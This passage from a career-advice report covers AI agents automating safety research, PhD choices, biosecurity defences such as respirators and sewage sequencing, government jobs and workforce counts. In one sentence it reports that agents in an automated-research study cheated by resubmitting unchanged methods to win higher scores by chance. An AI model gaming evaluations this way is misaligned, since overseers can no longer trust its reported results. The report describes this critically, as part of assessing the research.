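4. The agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the result, and the agent tried again, for up to 48 hours.

A method's score on each test was the share of the possible improvement it achieved, (*s* − *b*)/(1 − *b*), where *b* is the model's result before training and *s* its result after. Raising honesty from 0.6 to 0.8 would count as 0.5. The researchers combined three to five tests using a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent could not succeed by ignoring a difficult test. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

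For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Five agents at $4 an hour each would cost about $128 in model fees for that time, while a researcher working eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour would cost $1,200.

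The comparison favours the agents because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The AI result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it was probably partly luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and do not treat the comparison as a direct contest.

Another of their results bears more directly on judgement. Thirty runs that started from a human researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. For problems like these, an experienced person's suggestion about where to start seems to add little.

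But people had already made some of the hardest decisions by choosing the faults and tests and defining success. They also had to prevent cheating, which the study detected in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of those agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied how agents do research when they have no score to improve. The Princeton-led team gave Opus 4.8 agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is receiving an unexpected kind of data. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers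 then graded the agents' papers.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults in their computing environment and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Even specialists had underestimated the agents. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question expected them to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

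The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They had liked the agents' first ideas, which resembled their own, but the agents abandoned the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the research. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

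This evidence is independent of the AI developers but limited. It covers only two papers, and the graders co-authored the study and knew AI had written the work. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Kirgis and colleagues disclosed this and published the expert reviews. They also repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in similar ways, and they plan further tests with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

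The two experiments are compatible, because AI did well when people had already decided what counted as success, and badly when it had to decide whether a question was worth pursuing and what evidence would answer it. Choosing questions and evidence is therefore the part of research judgement most likely to last. A researcher who is good at choosing the next adjustment to a training method may soon have little advantage over an AI agent, but one who can tell that everyone is measuring the wrong thing will probably keep an advantage for longer.

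Even this could change. The AI reviewers in the Princeton study raised many of the same objections as the human experts. If AI can reliably recognise poor research, developers could use its verdicts to train models to do better research. But both papers in the study were poor, so the AI reviewers may reject every paper they see. Anthropic also reported in an essay, according to the news site gentic.news, that its best model picked a better next step than a human researcher 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% in November 2025. These are the company's own figures, and choosing a next step is much easier than choosing a research programme.

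Safety is another reason to want people who can judge research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI could produce convincing alignment research with serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then believe that a dangerous model was safe. If so, expert checking is more important, but today's experts may not be good enough at it.

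### Is a PhD still worth the time?

Junior work is forecast to decline within two to five years, about the time a PhD takes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the length of task AI can reliably complete has been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would double 15 times during a five-year PhD. Nobody can safely assume the trend will continue that long. Experts at a July 2025 workshop described in CSET's *When AI Builds AI* also disagreed about how far AI research would become automated. Still, a student who starts a PhD now cannot assume that today's junior research jobs will still exist when they finish.

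Short timelines don't necessarily rule out a PhD. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a graduate could start a safety job now and do 50 units of useful work a year. If she did a five-year PhD first, she would do 20 units a year as a student and 100 a year afterwards. If AI makes her work unnecessary after *T* years, starting now produces 50*T* units, while the PhD produces 100 + 100(*T* − 5) if *T* is more than five. The two are equal at eight years, so starting now is better if she is confident she has less time than that.

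The answer can change if she is unsure how long she has. Suppose she thinks four years and twenty years are equally likely. Starting now is then worth 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 600 units on average. The PhD is worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 1,600 = 840, because it lets her get much more done if AI progresses slowly. She might reasonably care more about the four-year case, since the danger would be closer and fewer people would have had time to prepare. In this example, starting now is the better choice only if a year's work is worth more than five times as much in the four-year case as in the twenty-year case.

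The calculation assumes that she can get a useful job today, which is hard for many junior people because few senior people have time to supervise them. It also assumes that a PhD would double her output. That is more plausible if she learns to choose questions and judge evidence than if she spends five years getting faster at running experiments.

Automation might make that judgement harder to acquire. According to the 2024 report, Iterators develop it by running many experiments and discussing the results with others. A student who leaves the experiments to agents could miss that practice. But she could learn from far more experiments than earlier students did if she predicts each result first and, when she is wrong, works out why. It would be worth looking for a supervisor who encourages this.

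She could also choose a programme that lets her leave with a master's degree after two of the five years. She could work on a safety question from the start and compare her options again each year. For someone who already has a good safety job or relevant engineering experience, a PhD is harder to justify, particularly in AI security, where 80,000 Hours warns that the work may not stay useful for long.

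## Which skills does biosecurity need?

Most AI safety work happens on computers. Biosecurity needs programmers and researchers too, but many of its defences are physical, so it also needs people who can design, test, sell and install them. The main physical defences are protective equipment, cleaner indoor air, vaccines and treatments, and systems that detect outbreaks early.

Franz and Alexanian asked more than a dozen established biosecurity experts which defences get too little attention, and published 12 anonymous answers for 80,000 Hours. The experts worked in governments, foundations, universities and companies. They seem to have answered around 2023, before the recent cuts to American biosecurity staff.

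### Protective equipment

A respirator is a mask that seals against the face and filters the air the wearer breathes. It works even against airborne pathogens that nobody has identified yet, so people can use it from the first day of an outbreak. One expert feared that if a virus were as contagious as the Omicron variant of COVID-19 but deadlier, essential services would struggle to stay open without well-fitting respirators.

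A mask's fit can matter more than its filter. Suppose a filter stops 99% of particles, but 10% of the air the wearer inhales leaks in around the edge. The wearer inhales 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 10.9% of the particles. A perfect filter would only reduce this to 10%, while halving the leak would reduce it to about 6%. Improving the seal requires mechanical engineers and people who can test designs on many different faces.

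Factories already make respirators in large numbers. The remaining work is mostly to improve fit and comfort, lower the cost, and find someone who will buy reusable ones before a pandemic. Another expert called this area "absurdly neglected" and thought people avoided it because they doubted they could make progress. The work also needs factory managers, logistics staff who can keep stocks near the people who will use them, and officials with a budget. rebuilding.tech's *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats* notes that some US government funding for countermeasures is limited to certain kinds, mainly pharmaceuticals. A lawyer or official who got that rule changed might do more for respirators than another engineer.

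### Cleaner indoor air

Ventilation and filters remove pathogens from indoor air. Far-ultraviolet (far-UVC) lamps inactivate them with light that barely penetrates living skin. These measures protect people who would not wear a mask.

If an infected person releases virus at a steady rate *E* into a room of volume *V*, the concentration settles at roughly *E*/(*λV*), where *λ* is the number of times an hour that the equipment replaces or cleans the room's air. Raising *λ* from 2 to 6 cuts the concentration to a third. In a standard model, someone who inhales a dose *D* has a 1 − e^(−*D*) chance of infection. If *D* falls from 0.5 to a third of that, the chance falls from 39% to 15%.

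Filters are ordinary products, but far-UVC is at an earlier stage. 80,000 Hours wants people to design ways to use it in public spaces, and imagines a founder who works out how to sell the lamps to city transport agencies. The work therefore needs physicists, ventilation engineers, and salespeople who understand how public agencies buy equipment. One of the anonymous experts, who worked on the technical side of biosecurity, thought far-UVC already got a fair amount of attention relative to its importance.

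### Vaccines and treatments

Vaccines and treatments have the strongest record. 80,000 Hours' *Biorisk research, strategy, and policy*, an older version of its career review, cites modelling suggesting that COVID-19 vaccines saved more than 10 million lives. But there were 1.6 million confirmed COVID deaths before anyone used a vaccine.

Researchers hope to shorten the wait for a vaccine with platform vaccines, such as those based on mRNA, in which developers change only the part that matches the new pathogen. A widely discussed goal is a vaccine within 100 days, which one expert considered both "extremely ambitious and extremely inadequate". If infections kept doubling every five days, they would double 20 times in 100 days, and 10 infections would become about 10 million. Respirators and clean air would have to slow the spread until a vaccine was ready.

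Biosecurity needs virologists, immunologists, people who run clinical trials and engineers who can expand vaccine production. It also needs people who can handle the difficulties of distribution, such as keeping doses cool on the way to remote clinics and writing instructions in the right languages. 80,000 Hours says that problems with financing, public communication and training health workers slowed the rollout of R21, a malaria vaccine.

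Biologists also need to judge the risks of their own methods. One expert warned that research on vaccines carried by modified viruses can teach people to engineer dangerous viruses, and that this research gets less oversight because people assume vaccine work is safe.

### How a sewage sample becomes an alarm

Early detection gives the other defences more time. *Increasing the Utility of Wastewater-based Disease Surveillance for Public Health Action* (National Academies, 2024) describes how news of Omicron reached the United States before anyone there had confirmed a case, so hospitals could take steps to keep intensive care beds free.

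Most laboratories look for a pathogen with PCR, a test for a known genetic sequence. SecureBio's *Metagenomics* compares PCR to searching a document for a specific word. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads whatever genetic material is in the sample, so it can detect a pathogen that nobody thought to look for. SecureBio's sewage project began in a biology laboratory at MIT, but its development shows that such a system also needs many skills outside biology.

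Statisticians had to work out how much sewage sequencing would be enough to detect a virus early. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, combined data from four sewage studies with figures on how common the infections were. *Scaling the NAO's Stealth Pathogen Early-Warning System*, written under the project's former name, Nucleic Acid Observatory, estimates the sequencing needed for a virus that people shed as they do influenza A. The project would typically need three large sequencing runs a week to flag the virus before about 2% of the population had caught it, which means up to 20,000 infections in a city of a million people. Open Philanthropy gave about $3 million to pay for sequencing on this scale.

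Programmers then have to find a few suspicious fragments among roughly a billion pairs of reads per sample. One program looks for signs of genetic engineering. According to SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning*, this program once found an engineered virus that turned out to be harmless and from local vaccine research. As the data grew, part of the program went from taking seconds to taking hours, until engineers reduced the time to a few minutes. SecureBio also uses AI models to judge the clear-cut fragments, which has reduced human reviewers' work by about 80% (SecureBio, 2026).

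Samples also have to reach the laboratory quickly. CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota, reported that the network sampled sewage from Cook County, Illinois, in September 2025 and that analysis 19 days later showed measles, apparently from one case among more than a million people. By March 2026, the network's fastest time from sampling to notifying a public health partner was seven days. SecureBio thinks it could eventually reach three days with much more investment. It has detected measles 21 more times but does not know how many cases it missed.

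How much faster detection helps depends on how quickly the pathogen spreads. If infections double every three days, raising the alarm 12 days earlier means one-sixteenth as many infections when the alarm is raised, but if they double every 30 days, it means only about a quarter fewer. SecureBio is especially worried about a "stealth" pathogen, such as a faster-spreading HIV, for which better sensitivity could help more than faster couriers.

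By October 2025 the network covered twenty cities. Each new site may have its own rules on contracts and sample collection, so legal and procurement experience helps. SecureBio's advertisement for a *Head of Partnerships* required strong contacts in US government agencies. The role involved recruiting sewage plants, airports and clinics as sources of samples, and winning contracts from bodies such as the Department of Defense and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

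Government is the obvious customer because a national system would cost far more than the project's grants so far. The think tank IFP proposes spending up to $100 million a year on a federal sequencing network that would be part of Biothreat Radar, a detection system the CDC has announced.

Finally, biosecurity needs people who can decide how to respond to an alert. Center for Health Security (2026), a Johns Hopkins University group, imagines a system that finds an unfamiliar respiratory virus in the sewage of three large cities. The virus's sequence differs by 15% from known influenza strains. Officials might have to choose between alarming the public over an error and losing the time the system was meant to give them. The group warns that without decision rules and trained staff, the technology could become "an expensive data generator". SecureBio's *NAO Head of Biosecurity Response* advertisement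 asked for someone to write rules for escalating an alert, prepare public messages that admit uncertainty, and rehearse the response with outside agencies.

SecureBio's pay offers suggest that it values government contacts about as much as scientific leadership. The partnerships job paid $150,000 to $175,000, almost the same as the $150,000 to $180,000 in SecureBio's *NAO Head of Laboratory Science* advertisement. SecureBio's *Genomic Biosecurity Scientist* advertisement offers less, $110,000 to $140,000, for investigating flagged sequences, though seniority explains some of the difference.

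### Are builders the scarcest people?

80,000 Hours believes that biosecurity has a greater shortage of founders and operations staff than AI safety does. It gives three reasons for this view but no figures on vacancies or applicants in either field.

One reason is that biosecurity is more mature, though this is truer of respirators and air filters than of detection. SecureBio can detect measles but is still improving its sensitivity to other viruses, and all five people it introduced in its March 2026 update had joined its laboratory and computing teams. However, one of the anonymous experts pointed out that no group could work with more than a few local governments, so expanding even an imperfect system takes many organisers.

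The second reason is that the work is more physical. This is probably the strongest of the three, since nobody can distribute a million respirators without factories and warehouses. But 80,000 Hours also says that the work needs capital and that founders are valuable partly because they can raise it. If the main obstacle is that nobody will buy respirators before a pandemic, ten more founders may just compete for the same few grants.

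80,000 Hours also argues that good operations staff can save more time in healthcare because it is slow and heavily regulated. A 10% cut saves over two weeks of a six-month wait, but less than a day of a one-week wait. However, staff can only shorten delays that are partly under their control, and a better-organised application will not help much if the regulator has no suitable rules for the product. Improving rules and guidance is a job for regulatory specialists and policy staff. For example, rebuilding.tech's *Accelerating the Defensive Deployment of Pathogen Sequencing* recommends clearer guidance from the Food and Drug Administration so that companies can sell cheaper sequencing-based tests.

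SecureBio offers a small test of the claim. In August 2025, its Nucleic Acid Observatory advertised four posts, two in science and two in partnerships and response. By March 2026, it had a head of partnerships. So it wanted operators as it moved from research to a working system, and it found at least one senior operator within about seven months. It was also seeking money to speed up its work and had set aside a promising experiment on bacteria because it lacked capacity. Staff and funding were both limiting it, so it is hard to say that either was the main constraint.

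*If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* goes further than 80,000 Hours and says the main constraint is people. It says the field particularly needs founders, operations staff, supply-chain specialists and people with government experience. The essay's author works with student groups at the Centre for Effective Altruism, mostly with students who want to work on catastrophic risks, and so is well placed to see who is interested but also has a reason to encourage them. A commenter mentioned a recent increase in biosecurity funding. If the new money goes unspent because nobody can lead the projects, that would be much better evidence that people are the main constraint.

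### Experts who would put other work first

One expert interviewed by Franz and Alexanian said that if deliberate attacks are the main danger, more people should work in law enforcement, intelligence and defence, where they might stop an attacker instead of limiting the damage. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* says Russia and North Korea are known to have active biological weapons programmes. Finding out what those programmes are doing takes intelligence work that a respirator company cannot do.

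Another expert, who admitted a bias towards government service, wanted the Pentagon to raise its spending on chemical and biological defence from less than 0.2% of its budget to 1%. That would require people to argue for the money and run the programmes. A third expert favoured prevention over response and recommended work on screening DNA orders, and also thought careers in intelligence services could do a lot of good.

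One expert also argued for basic research, saying "we really have no idea how accidents occur" in laboratories or which precautions prevent them. This expert thought even a thousandth of what governments spend on biodefence would transform biosafety research. But the field had hardly any jobs for newcomers. Existing biosafety officers mostly did regulatory paperwork, and the best tended to have a master's degree or PhD in biology first. Someone else wanted better models for predicting which pathogens could cause a pandemic, but accepted that only trusted people might be able to use them.

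One expert also saw a need for behavioural scientists. This expert thought governments had misjudged how people would act during COVID-19, and that researchers should listen to people's reasons for refusing a vaccine before trying to change their minds.

These answers show that the claim about builders depends on which defences matter most, but they don't directly contradict it. The experts were discussing neglected defences and advice for young people, and an expert who puts respirators first may well agree that someone has to manufacture them. Counting the experts' answers would not settle which defences matter most, because the interviewers chose whom to ask and several experts favoured the kind of work they already did. One expert said that fashion in effective altruism moved from policy in 2018 to technical work in 2020–2022 and back again, partly because the collapse of the cryptocurrency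 exchange FTX reduced funding. Someone who trained for whichever was popular could easily have finished after it went out of fashion.

### From "T-shaped" experts to "practical builders"

In its older review, 80,000 Hours recommended a "T-shaped" mix of skills, meaning broad knowledge of biosecurity and deep expertise in one part of it. It asked readers whether they had an aptitude for a research area such as genetics, epidemiology or security studies. It considered a chance of getting into a PhD programme at one of the top 30 schools a good sign, but not a requirement.

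The 2026 review lists "practical builders" first among useful backgrounds. These are people who can run businesses and solve real-world problems, with skills that include sales, recruiting, manufacturing and project management. The PhD test now appears only in the advice for scientists. 80,000 Hours notes that two researchers who contributed to an influential set of American biodefence recommendations did not have PhDs at the time.

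SecureBio's hiring fits this change. According to their biographies, only one of the five people in its March 2026 update has a PhD. One of the five had worked on gene-edited seeds and laboratory automation, and another had designed proteins for industry. A third collected nasal swabs for SecureBio for almost a year, then joined its laboratory full time shortly after finishing a master's degree in biotechnology. This is direct evidence that people can enter biosecurity from other industries or a junior post, but it comes from one organisation.

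Deep expertise still matters, though. Applicants for the response job needed at least five years' experience in emergency response, public health preparedness or biosecurity, as well as an advanced degree and existing government contacts, so a general talent for getting things done would not have been enough. These requirements are close to the old T shape.

Other parts of the advice are mostly judgement. Nobody has compared the later careers of builders and PhD graduates in biosecurity, or tested whether admission to a top-30 programme predicts useful work. The older review's guess that the choice of project matters more than the choice of subfield is plausible but also has no data behind it. A student who likes laboratory research has little reason to drop it just because 80,000 Hours now lists builders first. An experienced factory manager has more reason to take notice of the change,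 because they could easily have concluded from the older review that there was no place for them.

### Government careers

Governments control much of what biosecurity needs, including intelligence, regulation, diplomacy and large stockpiles. 80,000 Hours thinks the United States probably offers the best opportunities because of its influence, but warns that people usually have a better chance at security-related jobs in their own country, since governments may not trust foreign nationals with them.

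Some jobs require a security clearance, and an adviser without one may not be able to read the intelligence that a policy depends on. A foreign virologist in America might therefore do better at a university, think tank or nonprofit. Even at a nonprofit, visa sponsorship can depend on the job. SecureBio offered to sponsor a visa for its genomic scientist but ruled this out in its *Bioinformatics Engineer* advertisement.

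American biosecurity job openings have become much harder to predict. Under President Biden, as many as 30 White House staff worked on biosecurity. The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Embarrassing Bioweapon Reversal Exposed* reports that at times under President Trump, nobody has worked on it exclusively. Those who covered it included a junior fellow without a security clearance and two CIA employees with little expertise. The administration also closed a health security unit at the National Security Agency and broke up teams at two other agencies.

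By August 2026, fears about AI had led the White House to start strengthening its defences against bioweapons again, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026). Both articles rely on the same Washington Post reporting, which quoted unnamed former officials. A White House spokesperson replied that the White House had been developing policy for over a year.

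Research has changed direction too. *NIAID Staffers Ordered to Remove Biodefense, Pandemic Preparedness Language on Website* (Van Beusekom, 2026) reported that the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases would probably give biodefence a lower priority. About a third of the institute's $6.6 billion budget had supported work on emerging diseases and related threats. Its parent body, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), had lost roughly 20% of its workforce since January 2025. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, one senator said that at least eight of the institute's top ten officials had left their roles. The NIH director replied that they were still at the NIH and had moved as its priorities changed (Becker's Hospital Review, *NIH director testifies on staff turnover, funding cuts before Senate committee*).

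For a young scientist, this probably means fewer grants and fewer senior people to learn from. Experienced officials who have left government may also compete for the remaining jobs outside it, including those at SecureBio that call for agency contacts. But a White House office with very few specialists could gain a lot from one good recruit, unless another reorganisation abolishes the post. Former officials who still have clearances are best placed to take such a job.

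CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* describes a July 2026 proposal for $53.3 billion over three years to prepare for health emergencies, compared with about $20 billion if funding stays flat. About 62% would go to BARDA, the agency that develops and buys vaccines, treatments and tests, so if Congress agreed, much of the new work would suit drug developers and people who manage their contracts. The budget for the national stockpile would also rise from $750 million to $2.1 billion in 2027, which could create more work in purchasing and logistics. This is only a request so far, so applicants can't count on these jobs.

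The *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) is the UK government's second annual progress report on the country's 2023 strategy. In *The UK Has a Solid Biological Security Strategy*, Mauroni contrasts this with the American government, which he considers remarkably bad at reporting what became of its plans. According to *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026), the British report includes work, partly through international talks, on mirror life, which means hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural ones. Scientists who can work with diplomats would be useful for those talks.

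Regular reports make it easier to see where a government might recruit, but they do not fund posts. King's College London's *Two years on, Britain's Biological Security Strategy makes strides* says the real test was always whether investment would match the strategy's ambition. The Starmer government published the 2026 report but has since left office, so its successor could change the priorities.

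British agencies also hire for commercial skills. One Nucleus' *Senior Business Development Manager* advertises a job in the part of the UK Health Security Agency that handles vaccines and countermeasures. The hire would help sell the agency's expertise and services to outside organisations, and the income would pay for more of its work. Someone with a background in sales could do it without first becoming a policy analyst or a biologist.

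## How strong is the evidence of a talent shortage?

Advisers and employers have called almost every kind of worker in the previous sections scarce, from hardware security engineers to people who can get respirators manufactured. But there is a talent shortage only if employers have lasting vacancies that they cannot fill on the terms they offer. If such a shortage exists, outsiders should be able to find signs of it.

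### Signs of a shortage

The most direct sign of a shortage is jobs that stay vacant. Some vacancies are normal because replacing people who leave takes time. If people stay in a job for 48 months on average and finding each replacement takes two months, the job is vacant for 2 months in every 50, or 4% of the time. If the search takes eight months, it is vacant for 8 months in every 56, or 14% of the time. A list of current vacancies is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long each has been open. Even a long search can result from a slow hiring process, such as one with six interviews, rather than a lack of suitable candidates.

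Pay can also indicate a shortage. Employers competing for too few people usually offer more, so if pay in one speciality rises faster than in similar jobs, demand has probably outgrown supply. Flat pay is harder to interpret, because a nonprofit on a fixed grant may be unable to raise its offer even when it badly needs staff.

Employers may also lower their standards by dropping a degree requirement, hiring someone with less experience or training a beginner. An employer that rejects hundreds of applicants and still insists on ten years' experience may well be short of suitable candidates, but the rejected applicants can learn very little from this about whether the field needs them.

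### Other problems that look like a shortage

An employer that cannot find anyone may be offering too little pay. For example, a group of small nonprofits might want to hire 20 security engineers at $120,000 a year when only 8 suitable people would accept that salary. At $180,000, the nonprofits could afford 14 engineers, and 14 people would accept, so the shortage of 12 people would disappear. The nonprofits would still have six fewer engineers than they wanted, but now because they lacked money. Either training more engineers or giving the nonprofits a bigger grant would help them.

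Coefficient Giving, the largest biosecurity funder, has suggested that money is easier to find than people with projects. cwbakerlee's *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity projects* (2026) announced a grant round in which applicants first had to send only a form of up to 500 words. The funder said it had noticed that people with exciting proposals "are often too slow to ask for funding". This is some evidence that good projects could get money if their founders asked, but people looking for salaried jobs are in a different position. SecureBio, as described earlier, was short of both staff and funding.

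A field can also have too few supervisors for its recruits. The essay *If you’re agentic, work in biosecurity* calls people the main constraint, but it also says that the biggest constraint on any mentored research programme is the availability of mentors. Both claims can be true if the shortage is of experienced people rather than beginners. If five mentors can each take two people, there are ten places whether 50 or 500 people apply.

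Sometimes nobody has created the job. A commenter on *AIxBio looks pretty bad and it would be great to see more*, a forum post about the dangers of combining AI and biology, thought there were few good routes into work on worst-case biological risks, largely because worries about information hazards had discouraged people from building the field. A capable biologist who wanted this work might therefore find no job to apply for. Open Philanthropy's failed search for a security expert had a related problem, because the job matched no standard title.

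Finally, more people might be useful to society even if no employer has a vacancy. A town might be healthier with twice as many nurses, but an extra nurse will not find work there if its hospitals have no budget for one. Much of the writing about catastrophic risks treats the small number of people working on them as evidence of a shortage, but the headcounts below mostly support only the claim that the number is small.

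### How many people work on AI risk?

*How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI* (Hilton, 2023) gives the best-documented older estimate, putting the number at about 400 in January 2023. Hilton made the estimate for 80,000 Hours in about two days by combining three others. Each was measured in full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on the problem count as one. The estimate covers existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, which is narrower than catastrophic risk as a whole.

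| Starting point | Technical safety, mean (90% range) | Governance and strategy, mean (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch, a database of organisations and their staff | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) |
| An earlier estimate by Gavin Leech, adapted to include relevant academic work | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) |
| A separate list of organisations, slightly recategorised | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) |

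Hilton took the geometric mean of the three estimates, which gives less weight to an unusually high one than an ordinary average does. For technical work, this is the cube root of 196 × 580 × 267, or about 312. For governance it is about 107, so the total is roughly 420, which he rounded to 400. An ordinary average would have given about 460. He thought the true number was probably between 200 and 1,000.

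The total depends more on whom it includes than on which average is used. Hilton left out people who were still training for this work, engineers whose systems might be used for safety research but had another main purpose, and people working on wider problems such as relations between great powers. He separately estimated that about 800 people (range 2 to 2,357) worked in complementary roles, such as support staff. Including them would triple the total.

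80,000 Hours had previously published an estimate of 300, based on three or four hours' work. Hilton explained that the figure rose to 400 because the estimate had improved, not because the field had notably more staff.

A more recent count, from 2025, found about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The person who made it listed 70 technical and 45 non-technical organisations, then visited their websites and estimated how many staff worked on AI safety. This is a reasonable way to get a rough figure, but some of the entries are doubtful:

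- The list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.
- It gives the Center for Human-Compatible AI 10 technical staff, where a researcher there estimated 18.
- It gives the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence 25 people, though someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant.
- It misses many Chinese groups and university researchers who do not describe their work as AI safety.

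Some of these errors raise the total and others lower it. The missing researchers probably have the largest effect, so 1,100 is more likely to be too low than too high.

The count is particularly unhelpful for information security. Its AI security category contains five small organisations with 21 people in total. It has no separate entry for the teams that protect model weights at frontier developers, although the engineers Anthropic temporarily reassigned in 2026 outnumber those 21 people several times over. An estimate of the AI security workforce based on this count could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

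Zershaaneh Qureshi's February 2026 article for 80,000 Hours, *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, cites the figure of 1,100 and says it may be an undercount. It estimates that "a few thousand people" focus their work on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence, but does not explain how it reached that number. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, is confident from his knowledge of the organisations that thousands rather than tens of thousands of people work on misalignment. He also says that 80,000 Hours commissioned newer estimates from an expert forecaster but had not published them.

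At the other extreme, Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggests that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. Her rough estimate concerns staffing at AI companies, so it does not necessarily contradict the higher figures. The sources differ mostly in whom they count. A few hundred is plausible for company safety staff alone, and a few thousand if the count also covers universities, governments, policy groups and every major risk from advanced AI.

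To argue that the field is neglected, 80,000 Hours compares its estimate with the staff of the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity with 3,000 to 4,000 employees, and the World Health Organization, which has over 8,000. The comparison makes the field look small, but it doesn't show how many more people employers would hire. A commenter on Hilton's earlier estimate of 400 asked whether 80,000 Hours wanted that number to become 500 or 500,000. Another replied that a few thousand seemed like the minimum, judging by the resources that similar problems had required in the past. If 80,000 Hours' latest estimate is right, the field may already have that many.

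The field's growth is also some evidence against a general shortage. The same person counted about 400 people in the field in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. Some of the increase probably comes from a longer list of organisations, but employers must have found several hundred people in three years. They may have wanted many more, or had to accept weaker candidates, but the growth suggests that at least some kinds of suitable people were available.

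### Where does the figure of 160 in biosecurity come from?

*If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* says that about 160 people work full time on reducing existential risks from engineered pandemics and mirror bacteria, but does not say who made this estimate. It appears to come from a personal count by someone on Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team. As far as outsiders can tell, this is the only underlying count, so other sources that repeat the figure add no support.

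The 160 includes everyone at organisations squarely focused on existential biological risks, even those who took the job for other reasons. It excludes people for whom biosecurity is only part of the job, and people whose work helps somewhat but is not aimed directly at the problem. For example, it would exclude an official who splits her time evenly between respirator stockpiles and hurricanes, and a vaccine researcher whose methods might be useful against an engineered virus but were developed for another purpose.

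These rules make a large difference. Suppose 500 government scientists and officials each spent a fifth of their time on the worst biological risks. They would add nobody to the 160, but the method used for the AI counts would include them as 100 full-time equivalents. It is therefore misleading to divide 1,100 by 160 and conclude that AI safety has seven times as many workers.

The figure seems believable as a rough count of a small professional community. Coefficient Giving funds much of this work, so its staff probably know most of the organisations. They are less likely to know everyone working on the problem inside governments, especially in secret intelligence and defence programmes, which some biosecurity experts consider among the best places to work. The count came without a list of organisations or a margin of error, so nobody else can repeat it. Its author also wants to recruit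 people to lead projects and believes a lack of committed, capable people is holding the field back.

The figure of about 160 applies only to the group as defined, not to everyone in biosecurity or even everyone whose work would help in an engineered pandemic. It also does not show why the group is small, because too few capable people, too little funding or too few organisations could each produce the same number.

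### What employers say they need

Employers are better placed to know whether they can fill their posts. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports conversations with more than ten hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications. The managers struggled most to find people who could own and lead work independently and who cared deeply about AI risk.

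BlueDot's profiles of some of these people combine what several organisations said. An engineer should be able to turn vague requirements into a working system and help a junior colleague who is stuck. A research lead is already a recognised expert who can take a study from a question to publication. A policy lead has worked directly with government and knows how to get a memo to the right person. A communications lead has managed large budgets and has a public record of good work.

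These are mostly senior people, which fits what MATS heard in its interviews. Part of the difficulty is that the field is young. If only about 400 people worked directly on existential risk from AI at the start of 2023, very few can have five years of experience in it by now, and no training course can change that quickly. According to BlueDot, employers have adapted by looking for people with strong records on similar projects outside the field.

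This is the closest thing to evidence of falling standards, but it is ambiguous. Employers have relaxed a requirement that hardly anyone could meet, while still asking for an impressive record and the ability to start work with little help. An employer desperate for staff might train promising beginners, but these employers seem reluctant or unable to do so. Many are probably too small, since BlueDot says the organisations have fewer than 50 people. The senior employee they are trying to hire may also be the person they need to supervise beginners.

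BlueDot has an obvious interest in the result, because it says the biggest barrier for capable people entering the field is a lack of context and then recommends its own free 30-hour course. That may be good advice for an experienced engineer who knows little about AI risk, but a recent graduate could take the course and still lack nearly everything in the profiles. BlueDot also does not report how many vacancies the hiring managers had, how long those jobs had been open or how many people had applied.

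The main claim of a talent shortage in security comes from 80,000 Hours' 2026 review. 80,000 Hours says the field is short of people "across the board". It says demand is most acute in infrastructure security (protecting the servers, networks and accounts that AI systems run on), verification and hardware, and for the rare people who combine deep security experience with a real understanding of modern machine learning. It gives no figures to support this ranking and does not explain how it made it.

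The phrase "across the board" also seems too broad, because the same review says the field has far more junior than senior talent. A beginner and a security director with fifteen years' experience should not draw the same conclusion from it.

The evidence of a shortage is strongest for infrastructure security, because frontier developers pay for this work. But Anthropic reassigned its own engineers to security work, which shows that an urgent need does not always create a vacancy for a specialist.

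Much verification work depends on treaties that states have not yet agreed to. When 80,000 Hours says that demand for this work is acute, it may mean mainly that the world needs it, rather than that employers have many open posts. Someone thinking of training in hardware verification should find out which organisations are hiring.

### Looking for harder evidence

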